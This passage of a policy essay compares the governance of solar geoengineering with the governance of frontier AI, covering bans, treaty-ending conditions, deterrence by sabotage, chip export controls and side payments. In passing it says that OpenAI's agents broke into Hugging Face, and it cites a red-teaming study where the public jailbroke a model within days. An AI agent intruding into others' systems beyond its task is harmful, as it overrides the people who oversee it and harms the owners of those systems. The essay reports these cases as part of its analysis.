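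In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed four international institutions for AI: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set and perhaps monitor safety standards, a joint project on safety research, and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to give more countries access to advanced systems. The collaborative is the most relevant to exclusion, since a share in the benefits could persuade countries to accept the rules. But a general-purpose system that helps a country's chemists develop medicines might also help them develop poisons, so wide access conflicts with the aim of limiting who has dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues left open how to persuade countries to take part in the standards organisation, a question Weitzman could not answer either.

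### The proposed ban on solar geoengineering

Biermann and colleagues think that no assembly or coalition could govern cooling fairly. Governments would have to agree on where to inject the particles, how much cooling to produce, how long to continue and who should compensate whom. Biermann and colleagues think poor countries would need a collective veto, not just consultation, because the world's poorest people are the most exposed to mistakes. Some institution would also have to enforce the decisions, and the United Nations Security Council cannot act against its five permanent members.

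They therefore want governments to agree not to use the technology at all. The Non-Use Agreement campaign, which grew out of their article, asks governments for five commitments:

- no public funding for developing the technology
- no outdoor experiments
- no patents, including patents on ways to convert aircraft
- no deployment, even if somebody else has developed the technology
- no support for it in international institutions

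By December 2024 nearly 540 academics and about 60 advocacy organisations had endorsed the idea. Governments have accepted comparable restrictions before, such as the moratorium on mining in Antarctica and the limits on fertilising the ocean with iron.

A ban is simpler to run than an assembly because nobody has to agree on a temperature, and any fleet of aircraft releasing particles into the stratosphere would be a breach. But Biermann and colleagues say the agreement would bind only the countries that signed it. They hope that a broad coalition would still discourage researchers and funding agencies elsewhere by marking the technology as unacceptable. That stigma might well deter a university, but a government that had lost several harvests would probably care less about it. The lack of enforcement that makes a fair assembly impossible would also weaken a ban.

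Other scholars have replied that the campaign exaggerates the risks of experiments, would stifle legitimate research, and could silence people in developing countries who want to study the technology. Several surveys have found that people in poorer countries are more open to solar geoengineering than people in Europe. These findings make it harder to defend a ban on behalf of poorer countries, though they don't show that those countries would want to deploy the technology.

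A permanent ban also performs badly if nearly everyone comes to want cooling. In the earlier example with ideal points from 6 to 10, it produces a total loss of 10. Giving every country a veto would reduce the loss to 2.5, because the level would rise to the lowest ideal point, 6. With the original ideal points, the veto would hold the level at 0, as a ban would. On these numbers, a ban that countries could lift by unanimous consent would be clearly better than a permanent one.

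### Bans in practice

Governments have not agreed even to study geoengineering together. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries asked the United Nations Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of it, and the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked the request. A 2024 proposal limited to solar geoengineering also failed to win consensus. The assembly seeks consensus, which gives a veto to countries that want to keep their options open as well as to those that fear the technology, and in these cases the veto left the absence of rules in place.

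Some governments have acted on their own. In December 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, but supported further research and limited, licensed tests. Tennessee had banned geoengineering earlier that year, and Florida followed in 2025. Legislators in at least 28 American states have introduced or supported similar bills, many influenced by the false belief that aircraft already spray the public with secret chemicals. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, announced a federal bill to make outdoor solar geoengineering a felony.

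These laws could stop a company from launching balloons in Florida. A federal law would matter much more, because it would cover one of the two countries best able to act alone. But Congress could repeal it as soon as Americans decided they wanted cooling, and any other country could likewise repeal its own ban if its preferences changed.

Britain, by contrast, committed more than £60 million in 2025 to research on cooling the planet, including outdoor experiments. It would have to cancel much of this work to join a non-use agreement. Britain is also one of the ten countries that Horton and colleagues think could build a large programme.

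### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a similar demand about AI, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported building it.

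The statement is stricter than a ban on use, as it must be, because a superintelligent AI might be dangerous as soon as it existed, before its developer decided to deploy it. A scientist, by contrast, can release a few kilograms of particles without changing the climate, so the geoengineering proposal's ban on outdoor experiments mainly aims to keep the technology from becoming normal.

Like Weitzman's three-quarters rule, the statement puts the burden on those who want to go ahead. It also allows for a change of mind, so it is more flexible than a permanent ban. But it leaves open how much support is enough and who would measure it. Scientific consensus may also be a long way off, since the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study still disagreed about misaligned AI after three rounds of discussion.

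Inspectors would also struggle to know when an AI developer was about to break the rule. With solar geoengineering, they could see a fleet of aircraft years before it had cooled the planet by a degree. But they might not be able to tell from a half-finished training run whether the result would be superintelligent, so a treaty would probably have to limit something easier to measure, such as computing power.

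The statement itself binds nobody. A developer that wants to build superintelligence can ignore it and lose only some goodwill.

### How an AI treaty would end

Finke's paper, published in July 2026, deals with when limits on AI would end, which most treaty designs leave vague. Countries will hesitate to give up the benefits of AI if they don't know when the limits will end. None of the treaties that Finke reviewed, which covered nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly contain rules for how a dissatisfied country can leave.

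A good condition for relaxing the limits, in Finke's view, would have four qualities. It would track whether the risk had really fallen, even if companies tried to satisfy its wording without making AI safer. The parties could verify it, it would leave them enough sovereignty, and it would have worked before in other treaties. Finke graded seven options:

| When the limits would relax | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
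|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| When AI stops causing incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| When preparations for advanced AI are sufficient | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
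| Under conditions that the parties set later | – | – | High | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion and gives only sufficient preparation a high grade for it. But there is no agreement on a good test. In one study Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Treaty members who relied on the first result would have relaxed their limits too soon.

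An absence of incidents is easier to check, but one database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so the parties would need to specify how many were too many. A state that wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents itself. Having few incidents under the limits also would not show that AI would be safe without them.

Finke therefore recommends a temporary agreement. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the parties had not settled the conditions by then, they could agree to extend the limits for two years or let the treaty end.

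This design has a weakness that Weitzman's rule avoids. In his assembly, the level stays where it is unless an increase has broad support. Finke's treaty expires unless the parties agree to extend it, so a country that wanted to go ahead could apparently refuse every proposal and wait. Finke warns that developers who expected this might spend the treaty's last years preparing to expand. One remedy would be to keep the limits in force until the parties agreed to relax them, but then fewer countries might sign.

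A country could leave without waiting five years, because Finke would let any party withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. The notice period is that short because signatories might have to respond to an outsider that was catching up, and the fastest builders of a frontier data centre needed about four months. A signatory could also use the clause to leave for reasons of its own. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on similar grounds, and North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many governments do not recognise its departure. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

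Finke assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A company's government could fine it or shut down its data centres, so the treaty would be much stronger against OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory than against the United States or China. This makes AI companies easier to restrain than the most likely free driver in geoengineering, which is a government, but only as long as the company's government wants the limits.

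### The White House accord and the US–China dialogue

The agreements governments reached in 2026 are much weaker than Finke's design. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Gizmodo reported that in early October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

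The accord sets no limit on what a company may build. A company that wanted to deploy a dangerous system could adopt weak controls, pass an audit of them and go ahead. The audits may still help companies that are racing reluctantly. In the assurance game, each developer needs confidence that the others will halt before it will halt itself, and a credible auditor could supply some of that confidence. This would work only if rivals could see the findings and the auditors examined what a company was training as well as whether it followed its own procedures.

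China is outside the accord. Four days before the signing, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, The Express Tribune reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

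The channel could be valuable in an accident. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an attack. The channel would not restrain a developer that took a risk on purpose, since neither government has promised to stop anything. The dialogue might eventually produce such a promise, and any treaty like Finke's would have to begin with talks between the two countries.

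Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period on new models. Unlike the accord and the dialogue, this would bind an American company that wanted to go ahead, but it would not bind a Chinese one. It would also only delay the use of a model, not forbid it.

Finke's treaty is the only one of these AI proposals that would put a measurable limit on developers in both countries, and no government has signed it. A state that was racing reluctantly would have good reason to join and stay, but a free driver would either stay out or withdraw with four months' notice.

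## Deterrence, denial of means and side payments

A free driver that rejects every common rule may still hold back if acting alone becomes less attractive. Other countries could threaten to undo its work, keep it from getting the equipment, pay it to stop, or weaken its reason for acting. Only the payment needs the free driver's agreement, which would be a bargain over money rather than a treaty.

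### Threatening to cancel the cooling

No country can yet cancel another's cooling by technical means. Parker, Horton and Keith, in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, argue that any state able to make a believable threat to do so would in effect hold a veto over solar geoengineering. They describe a game with two moves. State A decides whether to cool the planet, and State B then decides whether to cancel the cooling. These invented payoffs fit their assumptions:

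| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A does not cool | 0 | 0 |
| A cools, B does nothing | 2 | −4 |
| A cools, B cancels | −1 | −2 |

If A cools, B will cancel, because −2 is better than −4. A foresees this and does nothing, so B never has to use its technology. The same result holds for any numbers where B prefers cancelling to putting up with the cooling, and A prefers doing nothing to paying for cooling that B cancels. A country with failing harvests might cool anyway if B could cancel only part of the cooling.

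For A to believe B's threat, cancelling must be cheap compared with the harm B expects from the cooling, though it can cost far more than the cooling itself. The side effects of cancelling on health and the environment must be tolerable, and the warming it causes must fade at least about as fast as the cooling, or B would be left with unwanted warming long after A had stopped. A must also know that B is prepared to act.

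Parker and colleagues think this threat would be more proportionate than a military one and would escalate more slowly. Both programmes would build up flight by flight, so the two governments could negotiate for months or years before either had much effect on the climate. B could also ask for less than a complete stop, for example by accepting a different programme or by letting A go ahead once it had promised to cut its emissions.

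The drawback is that any capable state would have this veto, even if few others agreed with it. One government could block cooling that nearly everyone wanted, or demand concessions for allowing it. Real governments would also be unsure of each other's intentions. B might bluff, and A might publicly commit to cooling before B could make its threat. If both then kept expanding their programmes, each hoping the other would give in, everyone would bear the environmental risk. Parker and colleagues hope that nobody develops the technology.

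### When the threat ends in a clash

Heyen and colleagues reach a less reassuring result, largely because the two countries in their model act at the same time, so neither can respond to what the other does. The ability to cancel can still help by making the alternative to a treaty so unpleasant that both countries sign one beforehand. The treaty can provide for joint cooling at the level that is best for the two combined, or for a moratorium under which neither intervenes.

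Each country's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual temperature and the one it prefers, and its costs grow with the square of its own intervention. Heyen and colleagues set the numbers from estimates of climate damage and of the cost of injection. On average, their two countries want 2.1 °C of cooling. With those numbers, the formulas give these outcomes:

| Gap between preferred temperatures | Nobody can cancel | Either can cancel |
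|---|---|---|
| Under 0.8 °C | Both cool, but too little | Both cool, but too little |
| 0.8 to 1.9 °C | Free driving | Clash |
| 1.9 to 2.0 °C | Free driving | Joint cooling |
| 2.0 to 3.6 °C | Joint cooling | Joint cooling |
| 3.6 to 4.0 °C | Joint cooling | Moratorium |
| Over 4.0 °C | Free driving | Moratorium |

In a clash, one country cools while the other warms. If the gap is 1.4 °C, the keener country produces 2.4 °C of cooling and the other cancels 0.7 °C of it. Their combined loss is about $37 billion, compared with $25 billion under free driving. The country that cancels is slightly worse off than if it had no means of warming, because the keener country cools more in response. It still refuses joint cooling, because it would have to pay half the cost for a temperature only slightly different from the one it gets anyway.

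The moratorium beats free driving only when the gap exceeds about 5.8 °C, since below that the world loses more from no cooling than from too much. With these numbers, the ability to cancel makes the two countries jointly better off only when the gap is in a narrow range around 2 °C or is very large. These ranges would be wider if cooling were much cheaper compared with the damage it prevents.

The bad result at large gaps also depends on the model's assumption that the two countries choose the moratorium when both would accept either treaty but disagree about which is better. Heyen and colleagues say they would be much more positive about counter-geoengineering if they could be sure that the countries would choose joint cooling instead.

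Finus and Furini, in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, call these scenarios "a bit far-fetched, a mix of science fiction and war games". That is fair about the technology, but timing would matter with any countermeasure. A cooling programme that started slowly would give the other side time to respond and the free driver time to retreat, as in Parker and colleagues' game. Two governments that had already built their fleets and staked their reputations on them would be closer to the clash. The Bologna students who could cancel each other's production did even worse than theory predicted.

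### Deterrence by sabotage in AI

Nobody could reverse an AI catastrophe, so an opponent would have to stop the project beforehand. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose deterring such projects with the threat of sabotage. Each state would expect its rivals to sabotage any bid it made for AI dominance, so none would make one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

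The proposal has an advantage over persuasion because it would deter a government that wrongly believes its AI is safe, as well as one that knowingly accepts the danger. The mistaken government will ignore warnings about catastrophe, but it can still fear losing an expensive data centre.

But it is much closer to an attack than counter-geoengineering is, and critics doubt that it would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. One objection is that a breakthrough in AI would be harder to detect than a missile launch, because it might be a change of method inside a building that looks the same from outside. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the red line is also too vague and may come too late, because a rival might have no time to notice and respond if AI systems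 began to improve themselves quickly. He wanted earlier red lines, which would be easier to see.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of escalation. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but this scheme requires a state to strike first, on its own judgement of what a rival is about to achieve. The rival might see the strike as the start of a war.

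Hendrycks and his colleagues had anticipated some of these criticisms. They suggested that governments build large data centres away from cities, eventually allow inspections, and make clear in advance how they would escalate. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work with incomplete information and imprecise red lines, and that the alternatives are worse.

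They are right that detection need not be perfect. Suppose a state gains 2 if its project succeeds unnoticed and loses 1 if a rival sabotages it, as in the table for State A. It will hold back if it thinks the chance of sabotage is more than two thirds. Their reply on red lines is weaker. If a rival cannot tell a bid for dominance from ordinary research, it will sometimes strike at a harmless project, and a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has little reason to hold back. Earlier red lines would give more time to respond but would forbid more harmless work.

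The scheme also works only if the project is confined to a few places. A threat against a frontier data centre cannot prevent the model's use once thousands of people have copies.

### Chips and aircraft

Controls on equipment can prevent free driving by making it too expensive rather than by making actors afraid to try it. In the earlier example of a $100 billion AI system with an expected return of $200 billion, controls would have to more than double the cost to make the project unattractive.

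AI development has an unusually narrow supply chain. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A few allied governments can therefore restrict almost the whole supply. They can also see much of the demand, because a large data centre takes up land and draws as much power as a city.

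Particle injection has no bottleneck of this kind. Sulfur is cheap and plentiful. The nearest equivalent is aircraft engines, which would probably have to come from a major manufacturer. Smith and Wagner's fleet would need 380 of them by its fifteenth year. Export controls could keep engines from a small country or a billionaire, but neither was likely to succeed anyway. The controls would do little to stop the ten states with their own aircraft industries, though some of those states still import parts.

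The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. That summer it agreed to allow them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department moved to reviewing such sales case by case. A control that the government will lift for a share of the revenue is partly a tax, which raises the cost of building AI but doesn't deny anyone the means to build it.

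Even strict controls don't stop all access to chips. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China the year before. Companies can also rent chips in other countries, and developers learn to manage with less computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips of a type that Nvidia had made to satisfy the first version of the rules. It estimated that the final training run cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

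As training requires less computing, a fixed shortage of chips excludes fewer developers from any given level of capability. If the computing needed falls tenfold every two years, a country limited to a hundredth of the leader's chips could train today's leading model in four years. By then the leader would have something better, so the controls would still preserve its advantage, but they would only briefly delay others from gaining a dangerous capability. Copying is even quicker, because a developer can download released weights or use distillation, which trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one.

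Chip controls therefore gain time, which is valuable if somebody uses it to make AI safer. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are at most six to twelve months behind in most cases, which suggests that the time gained may be short, though the gap might have been smaller without controls.

The larger problem with export controls on AI chips is that the United States, which imposes them, is also one of the most likely places for a free driver to appear. It has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, and its controls restrain China but not American companies. The controls may even encourage those companies to take risks, by making them confident of winning, or encourage China to build a chip industry that nobody else can restrict. To restrain both countries, suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere would have to limit sales to American buyers too, but they depend on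 American technology and protection.

### Paying the free driver to stop

When the free driver gains less than the others lose, everyone can do better if the others pay it to hold back. In the earlier free-driver table, the driver gained 2 by deploying and its neighbour lost 4. If the neighbour paid the driver 3 not to deploy, each would be 1 better off than under deployment. Economists associate this kind of bargain with Ronald Coase, who argued that people would reach it by themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

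Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, tested side payments with 264 students in the Bologna production game. The teams again played in pairs, then in groups of six. Some teams could not pay each other. In a "decentralized" version, any team could offer any other team 1 to 150 tokens to produce a stated amount. In a "structured" version, only the teams that wanted less production could make offers, and they could choose from only two payments and two production targets. Offers were binding, and a team that met a request was paid automatically. The exception was in structured groups of six, where the two teams that wanted the most production were paid only if both met the request.

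One good offer is enough in a pair, but in a group of six no single team gains enough to pay for the bargain. To bring the level down from 10 to the optimum of 6, the two keenest teams must each cut production from 5 units to 3. Each loses 40 tokens because the level is 4 units further from its ideal point, but saves 8 on production, so it needs at least 32 tokens in compensation, or 64 for the two. Each of the other teams gains only 40 from the lower level, so at least two of them must contribute. Paying to stop a free driver is therefore a public good, and each team would rather free ride on the others' contributions.

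In theory, every pair should have reached a deal. In practice, payments occurred in 48 per cent of cases in structured pairs and 29 per cent in decentralized ones. In structured groups of six, they occurred in only 28 per cent of cases. The groups of six did only slightly better than without payments:

| Groups of six | Average level | Total earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| No payments allowed | 9.8 | 586 |
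| Decentralized payments | 9.5 | 605 |
| Structured payments | 8.2 | 633 |
| Best possible | 6 | 716 |

The structured version raised earnings by 8 per cent and closed about a third of the gap to the best possible outcome. The decentralized version's gain of 3 per cent was too small to distinguish from chance.

Decentralized groups of six made at least one offer in 97 per cent of rounds, and a team was paid in 68 per cent, but the payments often achieved nothing. When these groups sent two or more offers to the two keenest teams, all the offers went to the same team 36 per cent of the time, leaving the other free to make up the missing production. In decentralized pairs, only 28 per cent of the offers to the keener team would have left it better off, compared with 79 per cent in structured pairs. The keener teams also turned down some offers that would have benefited them. Ghidoni and colleagues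 found little sign in the teams' chat messages that confusion or spite was to blame.

Simple, standard terms seem to help, and diplomats could supply them. Diplomats could also talk to each other, which the teams could not. In most earlier experiments on Coase's idea, people who could negotiate freely reached efficient deals, so this experiment may understate how well six governments would do. But it also made agreement easier than it would be in practice, because everyone knew exactly what the others wanted and nobody could break a promise.

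### What would an AI developer accept?

Paying off an AI developer would be expensive, but not absurdly so. The developer in the example expected to earn $200 billion from a $100 billion project, so a payment of a little over $100 billion would exceed its expected profit. That is about $13 for each person on Earth, a low price for avoiding even a small risk of extinction.

Paying one company to stop developing an AI system would achieve little as long as other companies could build the same system. They would have to be paid too, and the prospect of payment would attract more developers. Likewise, a country with no interest in cooling the planet could assemble a fleet of aircraft just to be paid to ground it. There are few enough potential geoengineers to limit this kind of extortion, but the number of potential AI developers is growing. The payers would also have to check that the work had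 stopped and keep paying for as long as the developer could resume it.

Payment also works better for some motives than others. A developer that honestly underestimates the danger needs evidence. An owner who already consumes far more than most people gains little from more wealth, and money is a poor substitute if she wants power or a longer life. A government that wants AI for its security would ask for protection, such as a verified limit on its rival's systems.

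Sharing the benefits of AI might work better, at least for discouraging a race. In the earlier example of the "suicide region", the winner took the whole prize of 100, and leading was better than following by 80. If the loser received a quarter of the prize, the advantage of leading would fall to 35. At a share of about 44 per cent, the advantage would disappear, and neither developer would have a reason to hurry. Ho and colleagues' proposed collaborative, which would give more countries access to advanced systems, could both reduce the incentive to race and attract countries to common rules.

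A promise to share is hard to enforce, however. A country or company that won the race might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to its word, so the losers would want firmer guarantees beforehand, such as shares in the company or joint control of its computers. Sharing is also less effective against a free driver than against a racer. Giving up part of the prize makes deployment less profitable, but a free driver will still deploy if the rest is worth more to it than a halt. Those who receive a share may also become less inclined to object to deployment.

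### Making the free driver want less

Other countries can also weaken the free driver's motive without threats or payments by cutting their own emissions, because a country that faces less warming will want less cooling. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, call this reason for cutting emissions an "anti-driver incentive".

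In their model, countries first choose their emissions cuts and then decide how much to cool. The cooling a country wants is a fraction k of the shortfall in the world's cuts, meaning the difference between the best total and the actual one. The free driver is the country with the highest fraction, K. If v is what a country gains from each unit of cooling up to its preferred level, and f is what it loses from each unit beyond that, the prospect of cooling changes its own cuts in proportion to

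f × (K − k) − v × k

The first term is the anti-driver incentive, and the second represents the familiar worry that cooling will make countries neglect emissions cuts. A country cuts emissions more than it otherwise would if k/K is less than f/(v + f). If too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, as Weitzman assumed, this holds for every country that wants less than three quarters as much cooling as the free driver.

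Suppose that five countries would each cut emissions by 1 unit if cooling were impossible, and that the best total is 25. With v at 0.8 and f at 2.4, their cuts change like this:

| Fraction k | Cut if cooling is impossible | Cut if the free driver can cool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1 (the free driver) | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **5** | **11.6** |

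The free driver now wants 13.4 units of cooling, instead of the 20 it would have wanted if cuts had stayed at 5. It has also nearly stopped cutting its own emissions, so the others' cuts partly replace its own. If excess cooling were about eight times as harmful as a shortfall, total cuts would reach 25 and the free driver would not cool at all. McEvoy and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which the threat of geoengineering led people, on average, to cut emissions more.

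Fear of cooling can also hold a climate agreement together, but both models of this effect show limits. McEvoy and colleagues find that strong anti-driver incentives can produce a large coalition, but one that does only a little better than countries acting separately. Finus and Furini conclude that the harm from cooling must be neither too low nor too high. Countries don't fear cooling enough to stay in the agreement if the harm is too low, but if it is too high, a country can leave without fear because the remaining members would rather make the missing emissions cuts themselves than let the cooling happen.

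Timing is a more practical difficulty. Emissions cuts take decades to change the temperature much, while a cooling programme could act within a few years. Anti-driver incentives might therefore stop a country from wanting a programme in 2060, but they do little to deter a country that is preparing to start one now.

AI has a counterpart to emissions cuts where a safer technology can supply what the developer wants. In Jones's model, with γ at 2, the planner would accept a 29 per cent risk of extinction for an AI that raised growth to 10 per cent a year and doubled life expectancy to 200 years. If medical research with safer, specialised AI tools had already achieved the longer lives, the dangerous system could offer only the faster growth, and by the same formulas the planner would accept a risk of no more than 4.3 per cent. A developer that sincerely wanted to save lives would then lose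 most of its reason to proceed. Like emissions cuts, the research would be worth funding even without this effect.

Commercial motives respond less predictably. If careful companies sold products that met most customers' needs, a reckless company would have a smaller market to win. But their success might convince the reckless company's investors that AI was profitable, and push the company to release something more powerful to stand out. A country that wants 13 units of cooling has no use for a fourteenth, whereas a company or government may always want to be richer or stronger than its rivals. If a government is motivated by fear of a rival's AI, only the rival can reduce that fear, by limiting its own systems in a way the government can check.
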